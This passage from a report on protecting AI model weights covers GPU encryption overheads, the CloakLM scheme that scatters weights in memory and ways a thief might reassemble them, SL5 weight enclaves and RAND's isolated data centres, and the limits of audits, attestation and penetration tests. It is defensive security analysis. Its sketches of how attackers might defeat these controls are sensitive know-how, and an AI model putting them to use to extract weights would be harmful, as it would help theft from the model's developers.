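The protection added a measured 2.28 milliseconds to a step that took 4.51 milliseconds without it. In a simplified test, recording the whole sequence of commands once and replaying it as a single command reduced the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent.

When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them also reduces the bandwidth of those links by 10 to 18 percent. Better software can't remove this loss, but engineers can limit it by spreading the model over no more GPUs than it needs.

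The individual percentages are less precise than they look. For the same eight-GPU workload, the paper gives losses of about 1, 3.6 and 4.8 percent in different places. The 3.6 percent figure is the median of five runs, and the others come from single runs, which varied by about two percentage points. The general conclusion that a well-configured service loses a few percent is still sound. But an operator who installs the standard software and loses a third of a GPU's output may switch the protection off.

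The measurements exclude the time taken to start the virtual machine and complete attestation. Loading the weights also takes longer, because data was copied to a protected GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second in one test, compared with 51.6 without protection. The contractor's repair would therefore keep the server out of service a little longer than before.

Protection disables the GPU's fine-grained timers and profiling tools, which an attacker could otherwise use to observe a program's activity. Throughput figures don't measure this benefit, and the benchmark did not test whether the protection withstands an attack.

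### Scrambling the weights in memory

Jain and colleagues designed a system, CloakLM, to make stolen memory harder to use, with or without a TEE. A GPU normally stores a model's layers in order and in long unbroken stretches, so a thief who copies the raw memory can piece the model together. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters them across memory in 2-megabyte pages. It reshuffles the pages from time to time, and it fills spare capacity on the PCIe link with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data.

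In the team's test, the attacker tried different orders of the copied pages until the model gave a known correct answer. The team had used this method to reassemble an 11-gigabyte model from unprotected memory in about eight hours. With CloakLM, the same method failed in that time on a model of only 64 megabytes, whose 32 pages can be arranged in about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ orders.

A cleverer attacker could look for pages that belong together instead of trying complete orderings of all the pages. This might be easy for a model adapted from a public one. A 16-gigabyte model fills about 8,000 pages, so comparing each with every page of the public version would take only 64 million comparisons. Jain and colleagues want reconstruction to cost a thief more than training a new model, but an eight-hour test of one method can't show that it would.

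They report no measurable slowdown from reshuffling once every 1,000 passes through the model. This may be optimistic, because a shuffle took between 1.6 and 3 seconds, and 1,000 passes at 20 milliseconds each take only 20 seconds. If each reshuffle paused the service for 1.6 seconds, the service would lose about 7 percent of its time.

CloakLM hides the order of the weights but leaves their values unencrypted. It would hinder a contractor who tapped the PCIe link or copied a GPU's memory, but it is not designed to protect prompts or encryption keys. Power analysis would probably still work, because the chip multiplies the same numbers wherever they are stored. A host administrator on an unprotected machine could defeat CloakLM by looking up where each page went. For this reason, Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who control the host's operating system, hypervisor or firmware.

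### Facilities designed around one model

Under the draft SL5 Standard, systems that hold a model's weights would run in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building and run only approved, signed software. Nothing in the wider protected network could connect to the internet. The draft is therefore written for companies that use their most capable models internally, for instance to automate AI research, rather than for public chatbots.

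A hardware limit on outgoing data would make it impractically slow to send the weights out of an enclave. Any data too large to send under the limit would have to leave on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Staff would also sometimes have a legitimate reason to carry disks out of the building, so the limit works only if someone checks what they carry. The draft gives no threshold for the limit and no estimate of what the whole programme would cost.

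RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a facility that only runs finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. For example, one diode could let questions in and another could let answers out. Engineers would mathematically verify the rules for crossing between the parts.

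Similar choices appear in Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides by a RAND researcher and a safety engineer on protecting an AI data centre from a state attacker:

| Decision | Their choice |
|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent, with delays accepted |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking |
| Design | Custom-built for one purpose |
| Equipment and supplies | Restricted |
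| People on site | As few as possible |

Under these rules the operator might never call in the contractor. If users can accept interruptions, the operator can leave a faulty server off until a scheduled visit and replace several parts at once. Comer and Young argue that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside", whereas a different design can, for example, reduce the number of visits.

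RAND acknowledges that limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make its design unsuitable for general use, and recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also claims that operators can build them today with proven technology. This seems to conflict with the task force's view that current accelerators fall short, but the two positions may be compatible, because a facility that does less can rely more on isolation and less on the chip for security. RAND's claim is untested, since it is still asking others to begin detailed design and prototypes.

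In the SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues also leave open how a company should screen foreign citizens and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow enough monitoring of staff. They would let a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

### How an outsider can check

Customers and regulators have four main kinds of evidence about these controls.

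| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published promise | What the company says it does, and what a contract lets customers enforce | Whether staff follow it |
| Third-party audit | That the controls an auditor examined matched their description at the time | Anything outside the audit's scope or after its date |
| Attestation | That a holder of a trusted key signed a report of particular software | Whether the key is still secret, and who is near the machine |
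| Adversarial test | Whether one team, with its own methods and budget, could break in | Whether a better team could |

Audits don't test anything outside their scope. Google's review of Intel's TDX software, for example, left out the kind of attack that TDXRay uses. Similarly, even a thorough audit of login controls can't show whether escorts recognise an interposer.

An operator could test that directly by sending in a hired contractor with a harmless imitation and seeing whether anyone stops them. The result would need careful reading. If staff caught the tester in all of $n$ independent attempts, the true chance of missing an attacker could still, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, be as high as

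$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If testers fail to get past the controls in all ten attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After a hundred failed attempts, that upper limit falls to 3 percent. Staff who expect a test may also be more alert than on an ordinary night shift.

Attestation is much easier to repeat, since a customer can ask for a new report every time they connect. But the chip computes its signature from a stored key and the fingerprint of its software, and neither changes if somebody moves the server from a guarded building to an unguarded one. A report could include a location reading from a sensor, but then the customer would have to trust that nobody had fed the sensor a false signal.

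Timing the reply gives a little more information. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a machine that answers within a time $t$ can be no farther away than

$$d = \frac{200{,}000\ \text{km/s} \times t}{2}.$$

A machine that answers within one millisecond is within 100 kilometres. That area may contain the provider's data centre and thousands of other buildings. An attacker who has extracted the signing key can answer from any computer there.

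Measurements of this kind cannot identify who has access to the machine. Only the operator's own records show that the contractor opened it.
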